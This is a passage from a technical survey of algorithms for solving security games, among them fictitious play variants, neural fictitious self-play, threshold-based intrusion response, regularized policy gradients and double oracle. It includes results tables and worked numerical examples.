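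The OptGradFP algorithm represents each side's mixed strategy as a probability distribution with adjustable parameters. For each guard, it draws two numbers from bell curves, one for distance from the center and one for direction, and maps each into the allowed range. With eight guards, the strategy has 32 parameters, the mean and width of each of 16 curves.

The program improves these numbers by policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If a strategy with parameters θ picks action a with probability density π(a) and earns reward r, the average reward changes with θ at the rate:

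∇J = E[r ∇ log π(a)]

The program samples placements, plays the games, and adjusts θ so that high-reward placements become more likely relative to low-reward ones. This requires a simulator that returns the result of a game, but not a formula for the best reply.

Each episode of OptGradFP has three steps:

1. Both sides draw 25 placements from their current strategies, and the program stores them in a memory of all past play.
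2. The program draws 250 past games from the memory. It keeps the lumberjacks' placements, redraws the guards' from the defender's current strategy, replays the games and takes one gradient step for the defender.
3. It does the same for the lumberjacks against the guards' past placements.

Because the memory goes back to the first episode, a random draw from it is a draw from the opponent's empirical strategy. As in fictitious play, each player therefore learns against the opponent's average strategy, but each step only moves the player toward a best response instead of computing it in full.

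Unlike fictitious play, OptGradFP outputs its current strategy instead of the average of past ones. Kamra and colleagues saw no clear way to average the distributions in a continuous game. In rock-paper-scissors, where averaging is easy, the average settled faster than the current strategy, which kept oscillating around the equilibrium.

One experiment compared five methods on a single forest with eight guards and eight lumberjacks. In this table, a "full" reply means training a new strategy through many gradient steps, and a "step" means taking one gradient step. StackGrad is an earlier method by Amin, Singh and Wellman.

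| Method | Attacker's reply | Defender's reply | Memory of all past play | Attacker's payoff against the final defender | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot adjustment | full | full | no | 661 | 2.3 |
| StackGrad | full | step | no | 596 | 1.5 |
| OptGrad | step | step | no | 481 | 1.0 |
| StackGradFP | full | step | yes | 399 | 5.1 |
| OptGradFP | step | step | yes | 398 | 3.4 |

Memory accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the guards clustered in a few places and left the rest of the forest open, whereas with it they spread out, some in rings around the center. Once the program had a memory, computing full best responses for the attacker took longer than taking single steps and did no better.

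The payoffs in the table are probably too low, because a determined attacker would search more thoroughly than Kamra and colleagues did. To estimate the attacker's best response, they tried 25 random placements of the eight lumberjacks, each against 25 draws of the guards, and kept the best.

They also trained a neural network to map an image of any forest to a strategy. Training on 1,000 random forests took about seven days, after which the network produced a strategy for a new forest in 90 milliseconds. On ten forests it had not seen, the attacker gained between 2% and 42% more against the network's strategies than against strategies computed separately for each forest, and 18% more overall. A separate computation takes about 3.4 hours, so the network saves time only if the defender has more than about 50 forests to protect.

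### Learned payoffs and optional oracles

Gradient steps fail when a small change in strategy doesn't affect the payoff. If no lumberjack's path passes near a guard, shifting the guard slightly still catches nobody, so the gradient is zero and the guard doesn't move. Bell curves are also a poor fit for some strategies, such as guarding one of two distant groves at random. Kamra, Gupta and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *DeepFP for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Action Spaces*.

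DeepFP replaces the bell curves with generative networks. Each network turns random numbers into a placement and can represent distributions of almost any shape. Policy gradient requires the probability of a given placement, which the program cannot compute for these networks, so DeepFP trains another network, the game model, to predict both sides' payoffs from their placements. Since the game model is a smooth function, the program can calculate how a small change in a placement would change the predicted payoff and adjust the response network accordingly. DeepFP no longer has to replay old games.

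In each round, both sides choose a placement, and the program plays the game and stores the result. It then trains the game model on stored games and updates each response network with one gradient step against placements from the opponent's history. One step per round is meant to be enough because the history changes little between rounds. The final output is the memory of past placements, which is the empirical strategy that OptGradFP could not use.

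An oracle can replace either response network. In the forest game, the lumberjacks use a network, because trees are dense enough to provide a gradient almost everywhere, and the guards use an oracle. The oracle draws three past attacks from the memory. For each lumberjack in them, it computes the region in which a guard would catch that lumberjack. Where regions overlap, one guard can catch several lumberjacks. The oracle then places guards one at a time, each in the region where a guard would prevent the most remaining loss. This is the coverage problem again, with regions in place of targets. The answer is approximate because the oracle samples the history, limits the number of overlaps it checks and chooses greedily.

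Kamra and colleagues first tested DeepFP on two simple games with known equilibria, including a Cournot market with two firms. DeepFP converged whether the players computed their best responses with neural networks or exact formulas, and much faster when both used formulas.

In the forest game with one guard and one lumberjack, they compared DeepFP with a linear program on a grid of 1,440 cells. The linear program was generally the hardest to exploit, though DeepFP did better on one of the four forests, since a grid is also an approximation. With two guards, the defender alone would have about two million grid placements, so the comparison stopped there. For larger teams they compared only DeepFP and OptGradFP, using a much more thorough search for the attacker's best response. It started with 50 placements, repeatedly kept the best ten and tried random variations of them, and played at least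 150,000 games per test. The table gives the attacker's payoff, averaged over five runs, so lower is better for the defender:

| Forest | Players per side | DeepFP | OptGradFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense arch of trees | 2 | 135 ± 15 | 187 ± 24 |
| Dense arch of trees | 3 | 138 ± 9 | 190 ± 24 |
| Dense central patch | 2 | 153 ± 51 | 213 ± 28 |
| Even cover with a treeless sector | 2 | 54 ± 4 | 49 ± 4 |

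DeepFP did better than OptGradFP where the trees were concentrated and slightly worse where they were spread evenly, a layout that suits OptGradFP's broad curves. DeepFP took 0.64 hours on average for 40,000 rounds, compared with 23 hours for OptGradFP. Keeping only the latest 1% of games in memory hardly changed the average payoffs.

Both methods can still get stuck. In a forest with three dense groves and almost nothing between them, one guard and one lumberjack ended up competing over a single grove, although the grid solution covered all three. The lumberjack's network had no gradient to lead it across the empty ground, and the guard responded only to past attacks. Such a run can appear to have converged while two groves are unprotected. With three guards and three lumberjacks, DeepFP usually spread to more than one grove, while OptGradFP mostly stayed around one.

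Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to either method because it assumes every reply is a true best response. Martin and Sandholm (2025) later tried to reduce the remaining error more directly in *ApproxED*. They train networks to approximate best responses, then adjust the strategies to lower the resulting estimate of exploitability.

### Replies with a known shape

Sometimes a theorem shows what form a best response must take, so the program only has to find a few numbers. Hammar and Stadler used this idea to defend a computer network in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) and developed it further in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). Their algorithm is called Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP).

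In Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, the attacker decides when to break into an organization's network and when to leave. The defender sees only alerts from intrusion-detection software, which ordinary clients also set off. The defender has seven countermeasures and uses them in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, the next four drop traffic that triggers alerts at successive priority levels, and the last closes the gateway to everyone. At every step, each side either acts or waits. The game is named after optimal stopping problems, which are about deciding when to act.

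The game is zero-sum. With l countermeasures left, the defender gains 20/l for using one during an intrusion and loses 2/l for using one when there is no intrusion. The defender also loses 1 for each step of an intrusion in which it uses no countermeasure. Each countermeasure raises the chance that the intrusion ends. The attacker is a worst-case opponent because it sees everything the defender sees and knows which countermeasures the defender has used.

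### Why the reply is a threshold

The defender can condense the history of alerts into one number, the belief b, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender updates b by Bayes' rule after each new observation. Suppose b is 0.1 and a burst of alerts is four times as likely during an intrusion as without one. If we ignore the chance that the attacker broke in at that moment, b rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31.

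Over a single step, a defender with one countermeasure left earns 20b − 2(1 − b) by acting and −b by waiting, so acting is better when b is above 2/23, or about 0.09. A full calculation must also account for later steps, because waiting brings more alerts and saves the countermeasure for later use. Hammar and Stadler proved that, for each number of countermeasures left, there is still a best response that acts exactly when b is at or above a threshold. The thresholds stay the same or rise as countermeasures run out, so the defender may be more reluctant to use the last ones.

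The proof requires that a higher alert count is always at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower one. Distributions fitted to alerts measured over 23,000 steps in a replica of the network met this condition in almost all of about 72 million comparisons between pairs of alert counts, so the condition is a good approximation but not exactly true.

The attacker's best response also uses thresholds if the defender is more likely to act as the belief b rises and is certain to act at b = 1. The attacker breaks in only when the defender's probability of acting is low enough, and leaves when it is high enough. With seven countermeasures, the defender's best response has seven thresholds and the attacker's has 14.

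### How T-FP learns and mixes the thresholds

T-FP finds a player's thresholds by trial and error. It moves them all at once, each up or down at random, and simulates the game. Then it moves them all the opposite way and simulates again. The difference between the two results shows roughly which direction is better, and T-FP shifts the thresholds that way. Each step takes two simulations however many thresholds there are, and T-FP takes 50 steps for each best response.

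The program uses a steep curve instead of a sudden switch so that small changes in a threshold matter. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender acts with probability 0.5 when b is 0.5, about 0.83 when b is 0.52 and almost 1 when b is 0.6.

After each best response, the program adds the new thresholds to a list. The player's strategy is a uniform mix over that list, which is the empirical strategy of fictitious play. Suppose the defender has stored thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for its first countermeasure. At a first decision with belief b = 0.4, the belief exceeds three of the four thresholds, so the defender acts with probability of about 3/4. Although each threshold is sharp, the mix makes the defender act more often as the belief rises.

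### Tests on an emulated network

Hammar and Stadler tested T-FP on an emulation of 31 devices, including servers and a gateway, that ran real software in isolated containers on one machine. Simulated clients produced ordinary traffic. During an intrusion, the attacker ran real scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits in random order. Each step lasted 30 seconds. T-FP learned strategies in a fast simulation that used the measured alert distributions, and Hammar and Stadler then tested those strategies in the emulation.

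T-FP ran for 500 iterations with each of four random seeds. Estimated exploitability fell to a small value, and all the learning curves were flat after about 100 iterations. One run took about five hours of simulation, plus 12 hours of testing in the emulation. The strategies performed almost as well in the emulation as in simulation.

They compared the result with fixed rules. One acted whenever any alert appeared, and another acted once Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection program, had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (about 60 seconds) against the T-FP defender and three steps (about 90 seconds) against the Snort rule. The any-alert rule cut the average to nearly zero, but only because it usually used every countermeasure, including closing the gateway, before an attack began. The T-FP defender blocked the most attack traffic. The any-alert rule blocked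 the most client traffic, and the Snort rule blocked slightly less of it than T-FP.

The fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the T-FP defender improved. But the attacker was learning to beat T-FP, so the gap might have been larger if it had adapted to Snort instead. The one-step gap also depends on the chosen rewards, since a larger penalty for disrupting clients would make the defender wait longer.

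T-FP converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, a general method that uses neural networks and doesn't exploit the threshold structure. Hammar and Stadler attribute this to the much smaller set of strategies that T-FP has to search. A dynamic programming method for games in which only one side has full information seemed to converge about as quickly, but its different error measure makes a close comparison difficult.

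T-FP is fast because the attacker chooses only when to start and stop, and the defender only when to take the next countermeasure. This restriction also limits the method, since neither player chooses which server to attack or protect. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on a working network.

### Larger intrusion games

*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives the players more choices. It proves that this larger intrusion game splits repeatedly into smaller subgames that can be solved in parallel, and that the defender's best responses still have thresholds. The resulting algorithm, Decompositional Fictitious Self-Play, reached near-optimal strategies in simulation and on an emulated network, while a leading alternative made little progress in the same time. Hammar's doctoral thesis,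 *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), combines these results and extends the approach to intrusion tolerance, or keeping a system running despite a break-in.

The most recent step is *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a software platform that automates the cycle of building an emulated network, measuring it, learning strategies in simulation and testing them in the emulation. Learning happens in simulation because an attack or a reconfiguration can take minutes in the emulation but milliseconds in the simulation. If a strategy does poorly in the emulation, the user collects more data, updates the simulation and learns again.

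Thresholds also appear when a defender keeps changing a system to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) proves that the defender's equilibrium policy in this problem is a threshold on the belief about the system's state, so a program could search for that threshold in the same way.

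## Averaging strategies in sequential games

After computing a best response, fictitious play must average it with the earlier ones. When each side makes a single choice, this only requires counting how often each choice has come up. In a pursuit or patrol, each side makes many moves and may learn things the other doesn't know. A strategy must then cover every situation that could arise, and simply averaging the move probabilities in each situation generally gives the wrong result.

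### Plans and decision points

An information state is a situation as one player knows it. For a patrol, it might be standing at the north gate an hour into the shift, after one alarm. A pure strategy fixes a move for every information state, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information states. A player with two moves at each of 20 information states has about a million pure strategies. Leduc poker, a six-card game that researchers often use as a test, has 936 information states, 468 for each player. Each state allows at least two moves, so each player has more than 10¹⁴⁰ pure strategies.

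A behavioral strategy gives the probability of each move at each information state, so the twenty decisions need only twenty numbers. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy, some behavioral strategy produces the same play against any opponent. Perfect recall means that the player remembers everything they have seen and done.

The average in fictitious play is a mixed strategy. To play it, the defender draws one past round at random before each shift and follows that round's plan until the shift ends.

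Recall matters because the guard has to follow the same plan throughout the shift. Suppose a guard walks around four sites in a ring, clockwise under one plan and counterclockwise under another. A guard who draws one of the plans at random at the start always completes a full tour. A guard who knows only the current site and tosses a coin at each one to choose a direction will wander back and forth, and may leave one site unvisited for a long time. A guard who remembers the first move can keep going the same way, and so takes each tour with exactly the same probability as if the plan had been drawn at the start.

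### Weighting each plan by its chance of getting there

Suppose the defender's old average strategy reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and searches vehicles there with probability 0.2. The new best response reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.1 and always searches there. The defender wants to mix the two strategies with equal weights.

A defender who tosses a coin between the two plans reaches the checkpoint under the old plan with probability 0.45 and under the new one with probability 0.05. A patrol at the checkpoint is therefore nine times as likely to be following the old plan, so the old plan's search probability gets nine times the weight. The correct average search probability is (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1)/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. Giving the two plans equal weight would produce (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6.

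Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, gave the general formula. If π is the old strategy, β the new one, and λ₁ and λ₂ their weights, the mixture μ at information state u is:

μ(u) = π(u) + [λ₂x_β(u) / (λ₁x_π(u) + λ₂x_β(u))] × (β(u) − π(u))

Here x_π(u), the reach of u under π, is the product of the probabilities of the player's own moves on the way to u. It leaves out the opponent's moves and chance events because they multiply the probability of reaching u by the same factor under both strategies. At the checkpoint, the fraction in brackets is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the search probability moves a tenth of the way from 0.2 to 1.

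In round t + 1 of fictitious play, the old average has weight t/(t + 1) and the new reply has weight 1/(t + 1). If the new reply is a pure strategy, its reach is 1 at the places it can lead to and 0 elsewhere. The average stays the same where this reach is 0. Where it is 1, the average moves 1/(t·x_π(u) + 1) of the way to the new reply, where x_π(u) is the old average's reach at u. After 99 rounds, for example, at a place the old average reaches 1% of the time, the average moves about halfway to the new reply, whereas the point-by-point rule would move it 1% of the way.

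Heinrich and colleagues proved that fictitious play with this formula matches ordinary fictitious play over full plans, so Robinson's convergence theorem also applies to zero-sum games with many moves. They call the method full-width extensive-form fictitious play (XFP). Each round takes time proportional to the number of states in the game, because the program finds each best response by working backward from the end.

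They also compared XFP with a point-by-point rule that Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth proposed in 1996. In five runs of 400,000 rounds on Leduc poker, the point-by-point rule gave noisy results, and XFP came much closer to equilibrium every time.

### Learning the average from records of play

XFP visits every state of the game in every round, which is too slow for large games. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also introduced fictitious self-play, which samples games and uses machine learning for both steps of fictitious play.

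A program that samples whole games automatically weights each plan by how often it reaches a given situation. Suppose the defender plays 500 shifts with the old plan and 500 with the new one. The old plan reaches the checkpoint about 450 times and searches 90 times, and the new one reaches it 50 times and searches every time. Together they produce 140 searches in 500 visits, a search rate of 0.28. The program can find the average strategy by counting moves in this way or by training a model to predict the defender's move from the situation. The two samples must come from play against the same opponent strategy, since an attacker who drew the patrol to the checkpoint more often in one sample would give that sample too much weight. Fictitious self-play meets this condition only approximately, by sampling against the opponent's current average, which changes more and more slowly.

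To compute a best response, the program holds the opponent's average strategy fixed. This turns the game into a single-player decision problem, which reinforcement learning can solve approximately. Approximate best responses are acceptable if their errors shrink to zero over time, as Leslie and Collins proved in 2006.

The learner does not have to start again in each round, because the opponent's average strategy has hardly changed. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game. If a reply falls short of the best possible payoff by ε, it falls short by at most ε + α(R − ε) after the opponent's average takes a step of size α. For example, with payoffs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the shortfall rises to at most 0.119, so the learner needs to recover at most 0.019 to do as well as before. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of learning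 per round guarantees convergence.

With 300 seconds of computing each, XFP outperformed fictitious self-play on six-card Leduc poker but learned more slowly on a 60-card version. Fictitious self-play had a larger advantage in a game modeled on the last betting round of Texas hold'em, which has about ten million states but only about 4,000 information states. When the players had realistic beliefs about each other's cards, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300. Fictitious self-play uses sampling to focus computation on likely situations, whereas XFP treats all situations alike.

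### Neural fictitious self-play

Counting fails when there are so many information states that most never come up twice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which replaces the counts with neural networks that can generalize from one situation to similar ones.

Each player has two networks and two memories. The best-response network estimates the total future reward of each possible move. The average network outputs a probability for each move, and it is the strategy that the player finally deploys. Each game then proceeds as follows:

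1. Each player chooses which network to follow for the whole game. With probability η, usually 0.1, it follows the best-response network, with an occasional random move for exploration. Otherwise it follows the average network.
2. After every move, the program stores the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation in the player's first memory.
3. If the player is following its best-response network, the program also stores the situation and the move in the second memory.
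4. The program trains the best-response network on random samples from the first memory. The target for each move is the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next move.
5. The program trains the average network on samples from the second memory, so that it gives higher probability to the stored moves.

The first memory keeps only recent records, because the opponent's strategy is changing and old rewards are out of date. The second memory has limited space but has to represent all past best responses equally, so it uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for M records is full, the program keeps the nth new record with probability M/n and discards a random old one. Every record so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. With room for two million records, for example, the program keeps the 20-millionth with probability 0.1. The falling probability corresponds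 to the shrinking step size of ordinary fictitious play.

The mixing parameter η is the probability that a player uses its best-response network, rather than its average network, for a given game. If both players always used their average networks, each could learn a best response to the other's average but would never play it, so the second memory, which records best-response play, would stay empty. Always using the best-response networks would mean that each player learned against only the other's latest strategy. With η = 0.1, each player learns a reply to a mixture of 90% average and 10% latest response, which is a rough estimate of where the opponent's average is heading. Players choose a network once per game, instead of at every move, so that the records in the second memory stay weighted by the probability that the best response's own actions lead to each decision point.

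On Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as XFP after 1,000 full passes through the game. Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. NFSP diverged when its second memory kept only recent moves, and it stopped improving early when η = 0.5. They also tested DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that corresponds to η = 1. Its strategy and the average of its past play were both highly exploitable, much as averaging the Cournot cycle did not solve the two-target game.

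Heinrich and Silver also trained NFSP on limit Texas hold'em with no poker knowledge beyond the rules. Against the three best programs from a 2014 competition, it lost 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans win about 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. In these matches, NFSP always made the move with the highest probability in its average network. The results therefore measure its strength against these three opponents, not its exploitability, which would be high for any poker player that never randomizes.

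### How much of the theory carries over

The weighting by reach is exact, and it applies to any zero-sum game in which the players have perfect recall. Fictitious play still converges with imperfect best responses and imperfect averaging if the errors eventually vanish. No theorem shows that they vanish for a neural network trained for a limited time. However, when Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best responses in XFP, exploitability kept falling over time at every error level they tried. Larger errors did lead to higher exploitability.

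The exploitability bounds of the two-target game do not carry over either, because they depend on exact best responses. A trained network may not find the best response, so its payoff is only a lower bound on the exploitability of the opponent's strategy.

A program doesn't need an average network if it stores every past best response and draws one at the start of each game, which reproduces the mixture exactly. Storing a full network for every round takes a lot of memory, but storing the strategies takes little when a theorem establishes the form of the best response, as with the threshold strategies of Hammar and Stadler.

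### Pursuit on road networks

*Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies NFSP to police pursuits. An attacker starts at one intersection of a road network and tries to reach one of several exits within a time limit. The defender controls four police units and wins if any of them meets the attacker at an intersection or if time runs out. The defender can follow the attacker's position in real time, for example by GPS, while the attacker knows only where the police started.

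Standard NFSP does not fit this game because its neural networks need one output for every possible move. With four units on a road network of 100 intersections, the defender has 100⁴, or 100 million, joint moves. Only a few are legal at any moment, for example 4⁴ = 256 if each unit is at an intersection with four neighbors. A neural network with 256 outputs would be small enough, but the move each output stands for would depend on where the units are, and Xue and colleagues found that this version learned poorly.

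Each network in NSG-NFSP takes a situation and one legal move as input and outputs a single number, so the program runs the network once for each legal move. The best-response network outputs the move's estimated value. The average network outputs a score, and the program converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. The networks represent each intersection by a list of numbers computed in advance from the road map, so that nearby intersections have similar lists.

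NSG-NFSP also simplifies the attacker's choices. An attacker who learns to pick one street at a time spends many games on routes that lead to no exit, while the defender trains against a weak opponent. In NSG-NFSP, the attacker picks an exit, and the program then samples a route to it. The attacker's best response is the exit with the highest average payoff in the last 10,000 games, and its average strategy is a count of past choices, as in a game with a single move. The attacker loses nothing by committing to a route, because an attacker who cannot see the police learns nothing useful on the way. However, an attacker who chooses only among exits can't learn which route to an exit is safest.

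On small road networks, with 7 or 15 time steps, the trained defender won about 80% of games against a worst-case attacker. Results were much worse when either redesigned neural network was replaced with the naive version, or when the attacker chose street by street.

The larger tests used a random network on a 15-by-15 grid and a map of Singapore's main roads with 372 intersections. To estimate the worst case, Xue and colleagues trained a new attacker against each finished defender for 200,000 games and then played 2,000 test games. An earlier exact method ran out of memory on all of these networks because it has to list every escape route. A defender whose units always took the shortest path toward the attacker never won.

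Xue and colleagues trained NSG-NFSP for five million games, which took three to seven days, and tested it after every million. Their main results use the best of the five tests, but their appendix gives all five. The table shows the percentage of games that the defender won:

| Network | Time steps | NSG-NFSP, best test | NSG-NFSP, last test | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 70 | 17.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
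| Random grid | 90 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Random grid | 300 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Singapore | 30 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 300 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

On the random grid, the fully trained defender did no better than random moves at 70 and 90 steps and clearly worse at 300. Xue and colleagues write that NFSP's design ensures convergence, but Heinrich and Silver showed this only in experiments on a small game, and the random grid results do not look like convergence. NSG-NFSP beat random moves by a wide margin on the Singapore map and on a map of Manhattan with 704 intersections. On the Manhattan map it won 43.5% of games, while random moves won 3.9%, although the test attacker trained for half as long as on the other maps. Nobody knows the true value of these games, so a 12% win rate could be close to the best possible or far below it.

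### A drone with a hidden battery

*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) studies a drone that guards four targets on a five-by-five grid and must return to a distant base to recharge. The attacker can see where the drone is but not how much battery it has. An attack takes three time steps and fails if the drone reaches the target in time. An alarm tells the drone which target is under attack. Each game lasts up to 200 steps and can include many attacks.

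Mareddy first trained the drone and the attacker as independent learners, each using reinforcement learning against the other's current strategy. Over five runs, the drone stopped an average of 25% of attacks in the first half of training and 9% in the second half. With NFSP, one run settled at about 87% after 2,500 games, and a second run was noisier.

These numbers are not directly comparable. The independent learners that fell to 9% appear to have trained with a battery of 12 units, which Mareddy later found too small for a sensible patrol to stop any attacks. The NFSP runs used a battery of 20 units, with which independent learners stopped about 30% of attacks on average and did not collapse.

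The 87% also depends on the attacker, which was learning alongside the drone. With the same battery, a hand-written patrol stopped only 25% of attacks by a worst-case attacker. Either NFSP found a far better patrol or its attacker was far from the worst case. Training a new attacker against the finished patrol would help decide between these explanations, but Mareddy has not yet reported exploitability.

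The drone's networks also lack perfect recall, because their input is the drone's position, its battery level and any alarm, with no record of earlier moves. Like the guard on the ring of sites, the drone cannot always stick to one of its past plans. Its average network may therefore behave differently from a true mixture of those plans. Mareddy plans to give the attacker a memory, to test whether it can infer the battery level from the drone's movements.

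### Self-play without an average

Another approach trains one network per player by policy gradient and uses the final network as the solution, without an average or a separate best response. Plain policy gradient fails because the strategies tend to cycle, as they did in the two-target game when each side replied to the last move. Regularization, a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, can stop the cycling.

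Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how this works. At each information state, the new strategy π maximizes:

(average value of the move) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/s) KL(π, πₜ)

KL measures how different two probability distributions are. The first penalty keeps the strategy close to the reference ρ, often the strategy that chooses every move with equal probability. The second penalizes distance from the current strategy πₜ, with a step size s, to keep each update small.

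The reference also shifts the equilibrium. In the two-target game, take equal probabilities as the reference and α = 1. At the regularized equilibrium, the guard covers target 1 with probability 0.74 and the attacker strikes it with probability 0.51, which gives an exploitability of 0.29. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.28, and the exploitability falls to 0.05. A smaller α makes the solution less exploitable but does less to prevent cycling.

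There are two common ways around this tradeoff. One is to reduce α gradually during training. The other, used by Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), is to solve the regularized game repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas MMD with a fixed reference has a guarantee only for the regularized game. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that R-NaD's guarantee assumes an exact solution in every round, which a neural network does not provide. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium in games with many moves and hidden information. The guarantee covers the best strategy found during the run, which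 need not be the last one.

### The case for policy gradients

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers dismissed ordinary policy gradients too early, partly because earlier comparisons used too little regularization. They tested this on five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves, and the fifth is a dice game with bluffing. The games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly in a minute or two.

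They compared seven methods. Three were general policy-gradient methods, including MMD and the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The others were R-NaD, NFSP, PSRO (which adds trained best responses to a growing game) and ESCHER (which is based on minimizing regret). For each method and game, they tried 50 random settings with three runs each, then reran the best five settings ten times. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted ten million steps.

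The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind. The order was the same when the trained strategies played each other.

Rudolph and colleagues name network security and intrusion response as fields where policy gradients could replace existing methods, citing the pursuit and intrusion studies above, but none of the five games they tested was a security game. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only the original version of NFSP, and that other settings might have worked better. All methods still seemed to be improving after ten million steps. Short runs particularly handicap NFSP because weak early replies stay in its average.

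Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with NashPG, a method that updates its reference strategy regularly and otherwise uses standard PPO. NFSP and PSRO often learned more slowly, even though both used PPO to find best responses, and in some games they ended further from equilibrium. In three games too large to measure that distance exactly, NashPG beat NFSP by an average of 0.12 to 0.17 a game. The practical version of NashPG has no convergence guarantee, and it works badly if the penalty is too weak or too strong.

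Two other results support the same conclusion. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned PPO and MMD, for about 5% more computation, so the rival methods are still improving. *BluffJAX* (2026) tested NFSP on two-player Texas hold'em against an opponent trained with ReBeL, which combines learning with search during play. NFSP usually lost money, although it had trained on twice as many samples.

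### Where the case is weaker

In very small games, fictitious play can still outperform other methods. *GARIP* (2026) reports exploitabilities for Kuhn poker, a three-card game with 12 information states. Fictitious play with exact best responses reached 0.043, compared with 0.076 for GARIP's own regularized method and, at their default settings, 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for MMD. Careful tuning would probably narrow these gaps, but a security agency may not know how to tune a method for its own game, and fictitious play with exact best responses needs no tuning.

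The usual reference strategy, which gives every move equal probability, also works poorly when most moves are useless. This is common in patrols and pursuits, where most routes lead nowhere of interest. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players must walk across a grid to the square for their chosen move and forfeit if they miss it. A penalty for straying from equal probabilities pushed players toward routes that forfeit. By the time the penalty was weak enough for them to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to make them mix their moves. One version learned nothing for about seven million steps.

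EMAgnet brings averaging back by using a moving average of the network's own past weights as the reference, so the penalty stops pulling toward bad moves once the player has abandoned them. It converged within two million steps in the same game. In most tests, the averaged network was also less exploitable than the latest one. Unlike NFSP's averaging, this method needs no second memory or separate training. However, averaging network weights does not reproduce a mixture of past strategies, so Robinson's theorem does not apply.

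PPO usually represents a continuous choice, such as where to place a guard in a forest, with a single bell curve. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) found that one curve could not represent the equilibrium in most of its test games. A policy-gradient method with several curves got close to equilibrium quickly. PSRO, which adds a new curve to its mixture in every round, got closer when it had more time.

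These comparisons mostly concern learned best responses, and much of NFSP's weakness comes from having to learn a new response while the opponent's average strategy keeps changing. They are weak evidence about security games in which a program can compute the best response exactly, such as a patrol boat's route, or in which its form is known in advance, as in the intrusion game of Hammar and Stadler. For pursuit or patrol games in which both sides must learn their responses, regularized policy gradients are now the stronger starting point, although no study has yet compared them with NFSP on the road networks or the drone patrol.

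## Growing a small game until it solves the large one

Fictitious play weights its past replies by how often each has occurred, so it can take many rounds to reach proportions that a linear program would find in a single solve. Double oracle keeps a short list of pure strategies for each side, uses a linear program to solve the small game made from those lists exactly, and calls the same best-response oracles as fictitious play to decide which strategies to add.

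### Three targets and one guard

The method comes from a 2003 paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, about a robot that crosses a building while an opponent's hidden sensors watch for it. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies on its list.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's restricted equilibrium strategy, searching all strategies in the full game.
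3. Add any best response that is not yet on the list. If there is none, stop.

As in fictitious play, the payoffs of the two best responses also bound the full game's value from above and below, so a user can stop early once the bounds are close enough.

Suppose three targets are worth 3, 2 and 1, a single guard can protect one of them, and the lists start with an attack on target 1 and a guard at target 1.

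| Round | Attacks listed | Guard posts listed | Restricted equilibrium | Bounds on the value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | attack 1, guard 1 | 0 to 2 | attack 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | attack 2, guard 1 | 0 to 2 | guard 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | attack (0.4, 0.6), guard (0.6, 0.4) | 1.2 to 1.2 | nothing |

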